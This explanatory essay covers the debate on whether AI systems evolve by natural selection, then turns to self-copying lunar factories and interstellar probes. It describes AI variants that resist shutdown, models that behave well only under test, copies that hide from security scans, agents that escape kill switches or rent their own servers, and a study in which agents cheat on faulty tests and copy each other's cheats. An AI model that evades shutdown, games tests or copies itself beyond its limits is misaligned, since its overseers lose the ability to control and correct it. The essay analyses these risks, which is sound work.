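People could lose control in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe even if every machine stayed as obedient as its makers intended. Hendrycks (2023), who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition would change the machines too. He expects the AI systems that spread furthest to be those that serve themselves at people's expense, even if nobody designs them that way. His main critics accept that AI evolves in some sense, but disagree with him about who does the selecting and therefore about what evolution will produce.

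### From competition to selfish machines

Hendrycks's argument has five premises:

1. AI systems, like other commercial software, meet Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: variation, inheritance and differential reproduction.
2. Competition leaves people little choice about which systems to copy. A firm that insists on a more cautious system loses business to one that doesn't.
3. Selfish systems spread better than unselfish ones.
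4. The forces that make animals cooperate will not make AI systems cooperate with people.
5. Once systems are more intelligent than people, people will be unable to remove the selfish ones.

For the second premise, Hendrycks points to the history of AI. Engineers could inspect the rules of Deep Blue, the program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Two decades later, AlphaZero taught itself by playing millions of games, and nobody could inspect its strategy in the same way. Language models then acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each stage, developers gave up some understanding in exchange for performance. This is good evidence that competition can make AI systems harder to understand, but a system can be hard to understand without being selfish.

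The third premise rests partly on a thought experiment. One company tells its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will do better whenever a crime would benefit the company. Hendrycks also compares a system that is easy to switch off with one that a firm's daily operations depend on. Managers will probably keep the second system longer, even though it has no wish to survive.

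Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that spreads a system's own information at the expense of others, whether intentional or not. He applies the word even to an AI that does a task so well that somebody loses a job. The first Unimate was selfish by that standard when it took over the die-casting press. This broad definition makes the premise easy to accept but weakens the conclusion, because General Motors could have switched the Unimate off at any time.

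Hendrycks then goes through the reasons animals help one another. Reciprocity lasts only while people have something to offer in return. Kin selection favours helping a relative when

relatedness × benefit to the relative > cost to the helper

AI systems have far more in common with one another than with people, so kin selection would make them favour their own kind. Hendrycks states the rule for kin selection the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version. Group selection would have the same effect once teams of AI systems worked better without human members. Moral reasoning would protect people only if there are moral truths to discover, those truths are good for people, and AI systems choose to act on them. This part of the argument convincingly shows that evolution would not make AI systems kind, but their developers still might.

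### What a five per cent advantage does

Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which George Price, a chemist turned evolutionary theorist, published in 1970. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it in this form:

change in the average trait = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is how much of some trait an individual has, and w is its relative fitness, the number of copies it leaves divided by the average number. The first term, the covariance (Cov) of w and z, measures selection. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. In the second term, Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and that of its copies, and E is the average over the population, so this term measures changes that happen during copying.

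Suppose firms are running 1,000 copies of an AI assistant, and 100 of them belong to a variant that is slightly awkward to switch off. Let z be 1 for the awkward variant and 0 for the ordinary one. Each month an ordinary copy leaves one copy on average, and an awkward one leaves 1.05, because managers are a little more likely to keep it and install it elsewhere. The average is 1.005, so w is about 1.045 for the awkward variant and 0.995 for the ordinary one. Then:

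Cov(w, z) = average of w × z − average of w × average of z = 0.1045 − 0.1 = 0.0045

If copying is perfect, the second term is zero and the awkward variant's share rises from 10% to 10.45% in the first month. Because its ratio to the ordinary variant grows by 5% every month, it makes up half the population after 45 months and nine tenths after 90.

If the developer notices and retrains the assistant so that 5% of the awkward variant's copies come out ordinary, the second term becomes 0.1 × 1.045 × (−0.05), or about −0.0052. This slightly outweighs selection, so the awkward variant slowly dies out. Customers could also reverse selection by deleting one in ten awkward copies each month. That variant would then leave only 0.945 copies on average, and the covariance would be negative.

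Hendrycks writes that meeting Lewontin's conditions turns the danger from AI into a question of degree. The Price equation gives that claim only limited support. Gardner stresses that the equation is true by definition and predicts nothing without further assumptions, and he mentions critics who compare it to a footballer's promise to win by scoring more goals. It cannot be used on its own to predict whether managers will keep more or fewer of the awkward assistants. Most of the dispute since 2023 has been about that question, which is in effect whether the covariance is positive or negative.

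### Obedient dogs and independent cats

In their 2025 reply, *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but point out that pedigree dogs do too. They accuse Hendrycks of using one meaning of natural selection to show that it applies to AI and a narrower one to predict what it will do. The ruthless traits he fears come from blind selection, in which nobody chooses what gets copied.

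Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as Darwinian to different degrees along several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals are copied, whether small changes have small effects on success, and how much success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. For AI, Boudry and Friederich care most about how much intelligent agents direct the process.

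Wild bacteria are at the blind end of that scale, and house cats are close to it because most of them choose their own mates. Farmers who save seed from their best plants without any long-term plan come next, followed by breeders with a definite aim. Aircraft designers are close to the directed end, because they choose the variations as well as the winners and can predict much of what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich put AI towards this end too. A company decided to build both GPT-4 and GPT-5, and GPT-5 was not the offspring of a GPT-4 that had competed in the wild.

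Selection by people can produce unselfish behavior. Owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them breeding, so many breeds have become meek and obedient. AI companies likewise have reason to discard a system that lies to customers or ignores instructions. Butler noticed in 1863 that people select machines for their usefulness, though he drew a gloomier conclusion. Boudry and Friederich admit that domestication does not guarantee safety. People also breed fighting dogs, and an army might select the deadliest AI it could make.

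Competition can also reward safety. Airlines compete partly on safety, and the bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988, which exposed poor security, helped to bankrupt the company. Boudry and Friederich give nuclear power as another technology that became safer, though they concede that AI is harder to regulate. A reactor can fail in a fairly small number of ways, while a general AI system could do harm in ways nobody has foreseen. Engineers also understand reactors much better than they understand neural networks. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders managed for millennia without knowing about genes. But they also mention that breeders sometimes produced poisonous potatoes, which suggests that well-intentioned selection can still produce unwanted traits.

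Breeders can select only for what they can observe. A model that understood it was being tested might behave well until the test ended, so choosing the best-behaved models would not remove it. Boudry and Friederich call this objection nearly circular, because a model would have to be selfish before it had any reason to hide its selfishness. They add that a Darwinian explanation would require deception to build up over many generations without the developers noticing. This is a good answer to the claim that natural selection would create deceptive machines, but it does less to show that domestication is reliable. The first deceptive model could arise by accident during training, and the developer's tests would then help to preserve it.

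Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks if AI systems "go feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for many generations. In that case, they expect selfish machines to evolve and to be a grave danger. They also expect very intelligent machines to plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. That offers people little comfort, because machines that design their own successors have also escaped domestication.

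### Breeders and ecosystems

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels joined the dispute in April 2026 with a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They call AI evolvable if its parts, its ways of learning and the conditions of its use can undergo Darwinian evolution. The abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, contrasts "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, with "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

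Selection and reproduction can also come apart. *Real-World Robot Evolution*, an article about robots that evolve, classifies systems by whether people help with each. Its scheme can be filled in with examples from this dispute:

| | People do the selecting | People do not do the selecting |
|---|---|---|
| People help with the copying | Commercial language models | Robots that compete unsupervised, with engineers rebuilding the winners |
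| People do not help with the copying | The Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |

In Tierra, a computer simulation by the ecologist Tom Ray, programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for memory and processing time. *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems* describes how they evolved. Shorter programs took over first because they copied themselves faster. Then parasites appeared, which could reproduce only by using other programs. Hyper-parasites and immune programs followed, and eventually some programs cooperated.

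Ray did not ask for any of this, and the programs had no intelligence to plan it. Tierra is therefore strong evidence that blind selection can produce exploitation in software, but much weaker evidence about commercial AI, because its programs had no customers and gained nothing by being useful.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues described in 2025, keeps an archive of programs that write code. It picks one, has a language model produce a changed version, and tests the result. In this way, the system can improve its own ability to make improvements. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry regard it as a step towards an ecosystem. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that success depends largely on two tests that people chose, one of fixing software bugs and the other of solving coding problems, so the process is still selective breeding. He is right that people do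 the selecting, but unlike dog breeders who select for floppy ears, they are selecting for skill at rewriting software, including the software being bred.

### Breeding for intelligence

The three researchers' main objection to the comparison with domestic animals is based on that difference. Farmers have selected for coat colour or the taste of milk, neither of which affects whether the animal can escape. AI companies select for intelligence, and people control other animals mainly by being more intelligent than they are, so each round of successful breeding narrows the gap in intelligence that control depends on. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that an organism can do harm without being clever, as the rabies virus does when it manipulates mammals far more complex than itself.

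Boudry answers that developers have bred chess computers for ability for decades, and although these computers now easily beat every grandmaster, they have become no harder to control. In his view, a desire to dominate has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection. Chess is a poor test, however, because a program that processes only chess positions cannot learn anything about its owner or off switch. An AI agent that manages software has to understand the systems its owner uses to supervise it. Boudry is still right that ability does not create a motive, but controls may fail if something else does.

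Müller, Steels and Szathmáry also compare attempts to control evolving AI with antibiotics. A drug that kills most bacteria leaves behind those that can resist it, and these multiply. Suppose a million rogue copies of a program are running, and ten of them happen to have a change that hides them from security software. Each scan deletes 99% of the ordinary copies and none of the hidden ones, and the survivors then copy themselves until there are a million again. Hidden copies make up 0.1% of the total after the first scan, 9% after the second and 91% after the third.

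A scanner that caught only half of the ordinary copies would select for hiding much more slowly, so a nearly perfect control can breed resistance faster than a poor one. The program might not have to wait for a lucky change. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* compares AI with bacteria that pick up resistance genes from unrelated species, because a language model could work out what it needed to survive and look for code that provided it. The three researchers therefore want people to control AI reproduction centrally and completely.

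The comparison with bacteria fits programs that already copy themselves. When a company rejects a model in testing, no copies remain to multiply, and the company can stop building models altogether, whereas a doctor cannot simply stop bacteria from dividing. Something similar could still happen slowly inside a company if developers base each new model on those that passed their safety tests, because they would also carry over any faults the tests missed.

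Another difficulty, according to the April paper, is that no single breeder is in charge. Anyone can modify a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. A company may select for obedience, a social media platform for keeping users' attention, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Boudry replies that medieval farmers bred crops without a central plan either, and that breeders with different aims should produce many kinds of AI, not one selfish kind. He compares harmful AI products to cigarettes, which companies made addictive for profit.

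People are to blame in the cigarette example, but that is not very reassuring, because tobacco companies kept selling cigarettes long after many people wanted them to stop. Hendrycks had similarly argued in an appendix that people who are nominally in control often choose whatever keeps them competitive, and for that reason he rejects the distinction between natural and artificial selection. This goes too far, because a breeder under pressure can still change course if a law or a strike changes the incentives, while bacteria evolve without anyone who could be regulated.

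### Cheating that spreads from agent to agent

Until late 2026, both sides based their arguments mostly on animals and small digital worlds. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on 20,111 AI agents. Vaid gave the agents programming problems with one faulty test that correct code would fail. An agent could report the fault or, against its instructions, cheat by writing code designed only to pass.

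Of the agents that worked alone, 7% cheated. Others worked in teams that shared a record of each teammate's code and whether the system had accepted it. When the record contained an accepted cheat, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of the agents in teams cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the instructions saying that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests.

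Catching the cheats helped, but it did not stop other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record cheated too. Agents cheated much more often after an accepted cheat than after a rejected one, but they could still learn a method from a rejected one.

In this setting, cheating meets Lewontin's conditions. Agents differ in whether they cheat, they learn cheating from one another, and they copy accepted cheats more often than rejected ones. The behaviour spread even though the models' weights did not change. Nobody wanted the agents to cheat, but an automatic check rewarded it by mistake, so Hendrycks was right that selection can favour a trait that everyone involved would have rejected.

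However, the trait did not last. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, so the handover removed about four fifths of the effect. Such a loss belongs to the second term of the Price equation. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, each able to see six neighbours' work, and planted one persistent cheater in each. Over three rounds, the share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30%, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

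Some ideas may last longer. *Mind Viruses* (2026) describes experiments in which an agent received an idea in its instructions and persuaded other agents to adopt it and pass it on. The agents also wrote the idea into files, so it survived the loss of their working memory. The idea did not spread to agents whose instructions warned them about such ideas.

Warnings also reduced cheating in Vaid's networks. When honest agents told the others about the faulty test, 12% were cheating after three rounds instead of 30%. The choice of model mattered even more. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied an accepted cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Customers who care about honesty can choose such a model, which is how Boudry and Friederich expect domestication to work. But customers have to know how the models differ, and testing each model on its own would have missed most of the difference,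 because most of the models that copied cheats seldom cheated alone.

### The exchange of July 2026

Boudry condensed his essay into a commentary for *PNAS*, where he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be dangerous but called the three researchers' view of how close it was "overstated". In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) appeal first to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious and irreversible harm. Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that caution harms people too. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, led to more deaths from air pollution because countries burned more fossil fuel. Each side can name a disaster that the other's policy might cause, so the principle does little to settle the disagreement.

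Müller and colleagues argue more convincingly that as AI systems become more complex, developers will increasingly have to judge them by their behaviour, and rare failures may not show up in tests. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every million tasks. A developer who tries it on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it 100 million tasks a day, it will fail about 100 times a day. Boudry points out that dog breeders also judged by appearances until recently. But a breeder's mistake affects one litter at first, while a company may install a faulty model everywhere within a week.

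The two sides also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues think it could give AI systems leverage over people and so help them start reproducing on their own. Boudry thinks language models only imitate the deceivers in the text they learned from. He argues that the deceptive markings on a moth's wings help its genes spread, while nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. This claim about language models seems too strong, because companies use customers' reactions to decide which models to keep and how to train the next ones. An answer that pleases a customer can therefore affect what gets copied even if it is false. Boudry himself complains that companies have bred AI systems to be sycophantic. Hendrycks predicted this in 2023, warning that a system could spread by appearing useful as well as by being useful.

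AI systems have copied themselves in experiments, though Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve. Boudry thinks some AI systems will probably go feral one day, either by accident or because somebody releases them deliberately. He expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with domesticated AI hunting down feral AI, and he notes that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. That is partly because parasites need living hosts. Machines that could maintain themselves would compete with humans for land and energy, and competitors can drive each other extinct. Boudry concedes in a footnote that early humans wiped out several large animal species, but he thinks domesticated AI would hinder feral AI.

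In practice, the two sides support similar measures. Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying agents but not the more general appeal to precaution. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, ask how a regulator would know when an ordinary AI system had become one that could evolve. They propose that developers assess five properties and keep records of each system's ancestry, including its instructions, memory and tools. They would also make release conditional on fixed limits. For instance, agents could not acquire cloud computing or install themselves without supervision, and developers would have to show in advance that they could shut the agents down.

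Most of these limits are prohibitions, and Rana and Singh do not give a number at which a system becomes too evolvable. The list of properties is still useful for judging how evolvable present systems are.

### Who does the selecting now

| Property | AI systems in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Making new copies or instances | Partly present: agents can start other agents, usually on computers that people pay for |
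| Passing on changes that last | Partly present: notes, files and shared records carry some behaviour over, but it often fades |
| Variation | Present: developers and agents both rewrite instructions, tools and code |
| Selection | Present: mainly through tests that people choose and products that people buy |
| Access to the outside world | Present: many agents can browse the web and run commands |

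By these measures, Boudry and Friederich describe today's AI models better than Hendrycks does. Companies decide which models to train and release, customers decide which to pay for, and both usually prefer obedient ones. Hendrycks's account better describes agents working in groups, where an automatic check can reward cheating and other agents can copy it before any person looks. This kind of selection has been weak so far because most agents start each job afresh. It will become stronger if companies give agents long memories and let them build on one another's work for months.

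Blind selection can take over only after machines can copy themselves and find their own electricity and computers, so they must already be partly independent. Competition between firms might push machines towards that independence, but the kind of natural selection that Boudry fears would come afterwards. Selection would then make the independence hard to reverse, because any machines that people failed to shut down would be the ones that left copies. Szathmáry warns that AI could replace or dominate humans in this way, while Rainey imagines people and devices evolving together as a single unit.

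People could also stop being the breeders of AI systems without any machine escaping. Claude already leads some of Anthropic's AI research, though under human supervision. If AI systems came to choose the training data and set the tests for their successors, the process would still be planned and directed, but no longer by people.

The earliest sign of a change may be financial. At present an AI agent stops running when nobody pays for its computer, so it survives only if somebody finds it worth the cost. An agent that could earn an income and rent its own servers could copy itself without a satisfied customer or a developer's approval. Rana and Singh's limit on acquiring cloud computing would forbid this, while a law like the one proposed in Argentina on AI-run companies might make it easier.

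## Factories on the Moon that build more factories

An AI agent with enough money could rent a server and copy itself onto it within minutes, but it could not build the server. To persist without people, machines would also have to copy their own hardware, starting from rock and sunlight. The most detailed plans for doing this describe factories in space.

Space is also a dangerous place to work. About two in every hundred people who have flown in spacecraft have died during a flight. Machines already do most of the work there. Around ten people are usually in orbit, along with more than 10,000 working satellites. But people on the ground still direct the machines. Freitas and Gilbreath (1982) remark in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, the report of a 1980 NASA summer study, that operating a robot probe took large teams of trained technicians.

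When a job is only dangerous, people usually do it by remote control, as in bomb disposal. In space, distance makes remote control harder. A radio signal takes 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and come back, so an operator on Earth can still steer a robot there, but slowly. The round trip to Mars takes between 6 and 45 minutes, and the round trip to the nearest star takes more than eight years. Machines that work further away therefore have to do more without people.

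### Von Neumann's instructions

In 1948 the mathematician and computing pioneer John von Neumann worked out how a machine could copy itself. Many people thought this was impossible, because machines seemed able to make only things simpler than themselves. Cars, for example, can't build the plant that makes them. A machine that carried a full description of itself also seemed to need a description of that description, and so on without end.

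In *The general and logical theory of automata* (1951), von Neumann imagined a machine in a reservoir of loose parts of about a dozen kinds. It has four components:

1. A constructor, A, builds whatever its instructions describe.
2. A copier, B, duplicates any instructions it receives.
3. A controller, C, runs the constructor and then the copier, puts the duplicate instructions into the new machine and releases it.
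4. The instructions, I, describe A, B and C.

The machine uses its instructions twice. The constructor follows them to produce a new A + B + C, and the copier then duplicates them without interpreting them, as a photocopier does with a page of text. Both steps are necessary, because a machine that only followed the instructions would produce offspring that had none and could not reproduce, while one that only copied them would never build another machine. Because the copier duplicates the instructions directly, they don't have to describe themselves, which avoids the endless series of descriptions.

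Living cells also use their DNA in both ways, reading it to make proteins and copying it when they divide. An accidental change to the instructions for A, B or C will usually leave the offspring unable to reproduce. But the instructions can also describe some other product, and a change to that part can pass harmlessly from one generation to the next. A university lecture, *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, stresses that von Neumann knew of simpler ways for a machine to copy itself and wanted one whose descendants could evolve.

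He left out much of what a real machine would need. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of self-reproducing machines, points out that his design had no source of energy and no way to repair itself. The design also assumed a supply of ready-made parts, which a machine on the Moon would have to make from soil.

### A 100-tonne seed

NASA's summer study tried to design such a machine. A rocket would deliver a "seed" of 100 tonnes, about as much as four Apollo missions could have landed. Mining robots would level the site, and five paving robots would use focused sunlight to melt the soil into basalt slabs. On this floor, other robots would set up a chemical plant to extract elements from the soil, workshops to cast parts and cut them with lasers, an assembly section, and a central computer. A roof of solar cells would cover everything. After a year, the factory would be a disc 120 metres across.

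The workshops and assembly section serve as von Neumann's constructor, and the computer serves as his controller and copier. Freitas and Gilbreath estimated that a full description of the factory would take 272 billion bits, or 34 gigabytes, which now fits on a cheap memory card.

The factory would then make 100 tonnes of its own components in each working year, enough for one copy. If every copy did the same, there would be 1,024 factories after 11 working years, including the first year of setting up. This would take 22 calendar years, because the study's timetable allows two for each working year. The reason is probably that a solar-powered factory would stand idle through the two-week lunar night. If the factories helped to build one another's copies, there could be 33,617 in the same time. Without such help, it would take some 65 years to build the roughly 3 billion factories needed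 to cover the whole Moon.

These dates depend on a copying time that the team more or less assumed. *A Self-Replicating, Growing Lunar Factory* (Freitas and Zachary, 1981) describes both the 100-tonne mass and the one-year copying time as trial values, and calls the figures for individual components "only crude estimates". Participants in a workshop held the same year assumed that a factory in the asteroid belt would need five years to copy itself, so ten doublings would take 50 years.

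### The last five per cent

Earlier studies of space manufacturing had estimated that a factory could make 90% to 96% of its own parts locally, a share known as closure, though these estimates were for factories that did not have to copy themselves. The remaining parts, which engineers call "vitamin parts", would come from Earth and include chips, ball bearings and precision instruments.

A 100-tonne factory with 95% closure needs 5 tonnes of imports for each copy. Ten doublings turn one factory into 1,024, and the 1,023 copies need 5,115 tonnes from Earth.

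| Closure | Imports per copy | Imports for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 tonnes | 102,300 tonnes |
| 90% | 10 tonnes | 10,230 tonnes |
| 95% | 5 tonnes | 5,115 tonnes |
| 99% | 1 tonne | 1,023 tonnes |

Delivering 5,115 tonnes at 100 tonnes a landing would take about 51 landings instead of 1,023. But imports double whenever the number of factories does, so the next ten doublings would need more than 5 million tonnes. Raising closure from zero to 95% cuts imports to a twentieth, but 4.3 more doublings cancel that saving.

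The last few per cent of closure is hard partly because the Moon has so little of certain elements. Its soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so a kilogram of copper would take about 75 tonnes of soil. The study's design avoided most such problems by using only 18 elements, but a copy of the factory would still take 4,500 tonnes of soil. A factory made from the 84 elements that American industry used would need almost 300,000 tonnes. In both cases, the first 90% of closure takes at most 14 tonnes of soil for each tonne of factory.

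Complicated parts cause a different problem, because making them requires more machines, which have parts of their own. If each kind of part requires r new kinds on average, then

total kinds of part = kinds in the first design ÷ (1 − r)

If the list starts with 10,000 kinds and r is 0.5, the factory must make 20,000 kinds in total. If r is 0.9, it must make 100,000, and if r reaches 1, the list never ends.

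Chips probably raise r more than anything else in the factory. The NASA design allowed about 7 tonnes for the machinery to make them. A single machine for printing the most advanced chips now weighs about 150 tonnes, more than the entire seed, and a chip plant also needs extremely pure chemicals and parts from thousands of suppliers. A lunar factory could use older, simpler chips for its motors and pumps, but an AI that could run the factory would probably need modern ones.

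Chips are light, so a factory could reach 99.9% closure and still import every one. Whoever supplied the chips could stop the factories from multiplying by withholding them, and the factories already running would eventually stop as their chips wore out. Čapek's robots were in the same position, because they could make everything except two ingredients. If imported parts lasted ten years, 1,024 factories with 95% closure would need about 512 tonnes of replacements a year to keep running.

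This dependence is useful to people who want to stay in control. The NASA team proposed instructions that would stop each line of factories after a set number of copies, and a radio signal from Earth that would cut their power. It then listed four abilities a machine would need to get round such a switch: forming new concepts, inspecting itself, writing its own programs and rebuilding its own hardware. AI agents already write programs, and a self-copying factory would be designed to rebuild hardware. A switch inside the factory may therefore not work for long, but people could still withhold the chips the factory needs. The team also warned that a machine which neglected its other work to copy itself would leave the most descendants, so natural selection would favour any factory that ignored its limit.

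### SpaceX's plan

In February 2026 SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, announced that it wanted robots to build factories on the Moon. *SpaceX serious about building factories on the moon* (Wall, 2026) reports that Musk repeated this on 4 August in the company's first earnings call. The factories would make satellites called Starmind, which would do AI computing in space. SpaceX wants a million of them in Earth orbit first. Musk said that lunar production could eventually launch a thousand or even a million times "the economy of Earth in terms of intelligence".

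*Elon Musk wants to build AI satellite factories on the moon* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports from SpaceX's stock-market filing that the factories would use lunar materials but get their chips from Earth, so the plan doesn't aim for full closure. This makes sense because solar panels and radiators are heavy and fairly simple, while chips are light and very hard to make. However, the factories could not expand without shipments from Earth.

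The commercial reason for building factories on the Moon is cheaper launches. SpaceX wants to build a mass driver, an electromagnetic track that would throw satellites off the Moon without a rocket. Reaching lunar escape speed takes about 0.8 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, less than a twentieth of the energy needed to escape Earth, and there is no air to slow the satellites. *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon* (Kovac, 2026) quotes Patrick Suermann, a professor of construction science, who thinks a lunar factory would probably make economic sense because fuel is the most expensive part of a launch. Fuel is a small part of the cost, and most of the money goes on the rocket and its operation. But a mass driver would save the rocket too, so his conclusion could still be right.

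Computing is also a good product to make on the Moon because the results can return to Earth by radio, whereas lunar steel would have to be shipped to a planet that already has plenty. The weak point in the business case is that launching satellites from Earth may become much cheaper. SpaceX says its Starship rocket will cut launch costs to a tenth of what they are with its present rocket, which would reduce the savings from a lunar factory.

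Very little of the funding announced so far is for factories. In November 2026 NASA chose eight companies, including SpaceX, to compete for contracts worth up to $10 billion to deliver equipment to the Moon. NASA wants a base where astronauts can live and work, with power, cargo and communications systems in place between 2029 and 2032. A factory could use the same landing sites and power lines, but someone other than NASA would have to pay for it. In August SpaceX reported a quarterly operating loss of $143 million. It lost $542 million on its space business and $1.257 billion on AI, partly offset by profits from its Starlink communications satellites.

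Osmonbekov notes that nobody has yet worked out how to move the equipment, generate enough electricity or keep the site in contact with Earth. Lunar dust is sharp and gets into joints and seals, and the nights are colder than −100°C. Musk gave no details about the robots, though Wall presumes he means Optimus, a humanoid made by his car company, Tesla. Humanoids are still being tested in warehouses, where a technician can pick one up when it falls. *Bootstrapping Space Industry* (2017) estimated that most of the missing technology for a self-expanding lunar industry was in robotics and 3D printing. Operators on Earth will probably do some of the robots' thinking for the first factories.

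### How fast a robot industry could double on Earth

Machines may well copy themselves on Earth before they do so on the Moon, because Earth already has the copper mines and chip plants they would need. Freitas and Gilbreath describe an industrial country as a self-copying system of people and machines working together. Such a country already makes nearly all its own parts, so the remaining step is to replace the people with machines.

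The number of industrial robots in the world's factories recently doubled in a little under seven years, with people doing most of the building. Estimated doubling times for an industry without human labour are much shorter. Robin Hanson estimated a few weeks for the em economy. In their 2025 essay *The Industrial Explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson guess that fully automated factories would take roughly a year to double at first, and less as technology improved.

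A simple sum shows how such an estimate works:

yearly growth = share of output reinvested × output ÷ value of the machinery − share of machinery that wears out

Suppose that mines, power stations, factories and robots worth $150 billion produce $100 billion of goods a year, and a tenth of the machinery wears out each year. If all the output goes into more machinery, the stock of machinery grows by 57% a year and doubles in about 18 months. If people consume half of the output, the stock doubles in a little over three years. Based on these invented numbers, a doubling time of a year or two looks possible without new physics. Doubling in a few weeks would require machinery that produced its own value many times a year.

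The essential part that takes longest to produce limits how fast factories can multiply. A chip plant takes years to build, and a new copper mine often takes more than a decade to open. Some of that time goes on permits and waiting for scarce workers. Robots might reduce it, but concrete still has to set. The first doublings could be much slower than calculated, unless machines found ways to do without whatever was scarce.

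### Six hours of sunlight

Freitas and Gilbreath also considered probes that would copy themselves at other stars, and estimated that these could explore the whole Milky Way in less than a million years. The number of probes would double repeatedly at first, but growth would eventually slow. No probe can travel faster than light, so the number of stars within reach grows only with the cube of the elapsed time.

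In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) asked what it would take to reach other galaxies, so that they could judge how puzzling it is that astronomers have seen no alien probes. They looked for designs that known physics allows, assuming that engineers will one day be able to copy anything found in nature and automate any task.

Their probe carries a self-copying machine that weighs 30 grams. They chose this size partly because an acorn can weigh one gram and grow into a large tree that runs on sunlight and makes more acorns. Nobody knows how to build such a machine. Their upper limit is 500 tonnes, which comes from a much more conservative 1980 design.

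The energy would come from a swarm of mirrors around the Sun, made from the planet Mercury. A square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury would power the first mining machines. These would launch material into orbit to become more collectors, which would beam power back for more mining. If each batch took five years to process, the planet would be gone in 31 years, with most of it disappearing in the last four.

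A probe then needs enough fuel to stop when it arrives. For a rocket that ends up with mass m, the starting mass is

M = m × exp(artanh(v / c) / u)

where v is its speed, c is the speed of light, and u measures the performance of the engine, about 0.084 for nuclear fusion. At 80% of the speed of light, M is about 450,000 times m, so 30 grams of cargo requires a probe of nearly 14 tonnes. Armstrong and Sandberg round this up to 15.

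Each probe needs 9 × 10²⁰ joules to reach that speed, nearly nine years of the world's present electricity use. The plan is to send two probes to each of 762 million galaxies, which takes 1.37 × 10³⁰ joules. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules a second. If the mirrors capture a third of that and the launchers lose half of it, the launch takes six hours. With 500-tonne machines instead of 30-gram ones, it would take 11,400 years.

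The same formula shows why machines would be easier to send than people. A person weighing 70 kilograms would need a rocket of about 32,000 tonnes to stop from that speed, before counting air, food or shielding. A ship with a crew and a factory would weigh thousands of tonnes even without its fuel. Machines could also stay inactive for millions of years and survive much stronger acceleration, and a duplicate could replace any machine lost on the way. Human minds might also travel more easily as data. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that a gram of diamond could store about as many brain emulations as there are people in Britain.

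They consider their assumptions about engines and dust the weakest. At these speeds, a speck of dust hits like a grenade. They limit collisions by giving the probe a cross-section of one square centimetre, but at the density of water, a 15-tonne probe that thin would be 150 kilometres long. A thicker probe would almost certainly need a shield, which they mention as a possibility but do not design. Trips to nearby stars would be far easier because the probes could travel more slowly and would meet much less dust.

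### Reasons the probes might never leave

One objection is that copying errors would build up until the probes failed or turned into something else. Suppose a probe's instructions are as long as those of the NASA factory, and the copier makes one error in every trillion bits. About a quarter of the copies would contain an error. But if the probe stored the instructions three times and took a majority vote on each bit, fewer than one copy in a trillion would contain an error, provided the errors were independent. Von Neumann saw a limit to such checking, because the machine that checks for errors can make errors too.

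Armstrong and Sandberg's plan also gives errors little chance to accumulate. Probes would fly directly to each galaxy and from there to its stars. Most would be only two or three generations from home, so accidental errors seem manageable. Intelligent probes might still deliberately rewrite their own instructions, and their makers would be too far away to intervene.

The lack of any return on the investment is a stronger objection. A probe sent to a star 100 light years away at 80% of the speed of light would arrive after 125 years, and its first message would take another 100 to come back. An investor who wanted 5% a year would need about $59,000 for every dollar spent, and nothing heavier than information could come back at a reasonable cost. The economic argument for moving machines from dangerous jobs into factories, and perhaps to the Moon, therefore stops applying somewhere in the solar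 system, and expanding further would require another motive.

Armstrong and Sandberg list several reasons a civilisation might spread through the universe. Some groups may think it right to fill the universe with life, others may want to escape their rulers or survive a disaster at home, and a civilisation may fear that rivals will get there first. They argue that a single enthusiastic group would be enough to start, so preventing the expansion would require everyone able to launch to decide against it. Rulers who wanted to stop others from escaping might send "police probes" ahead of them.

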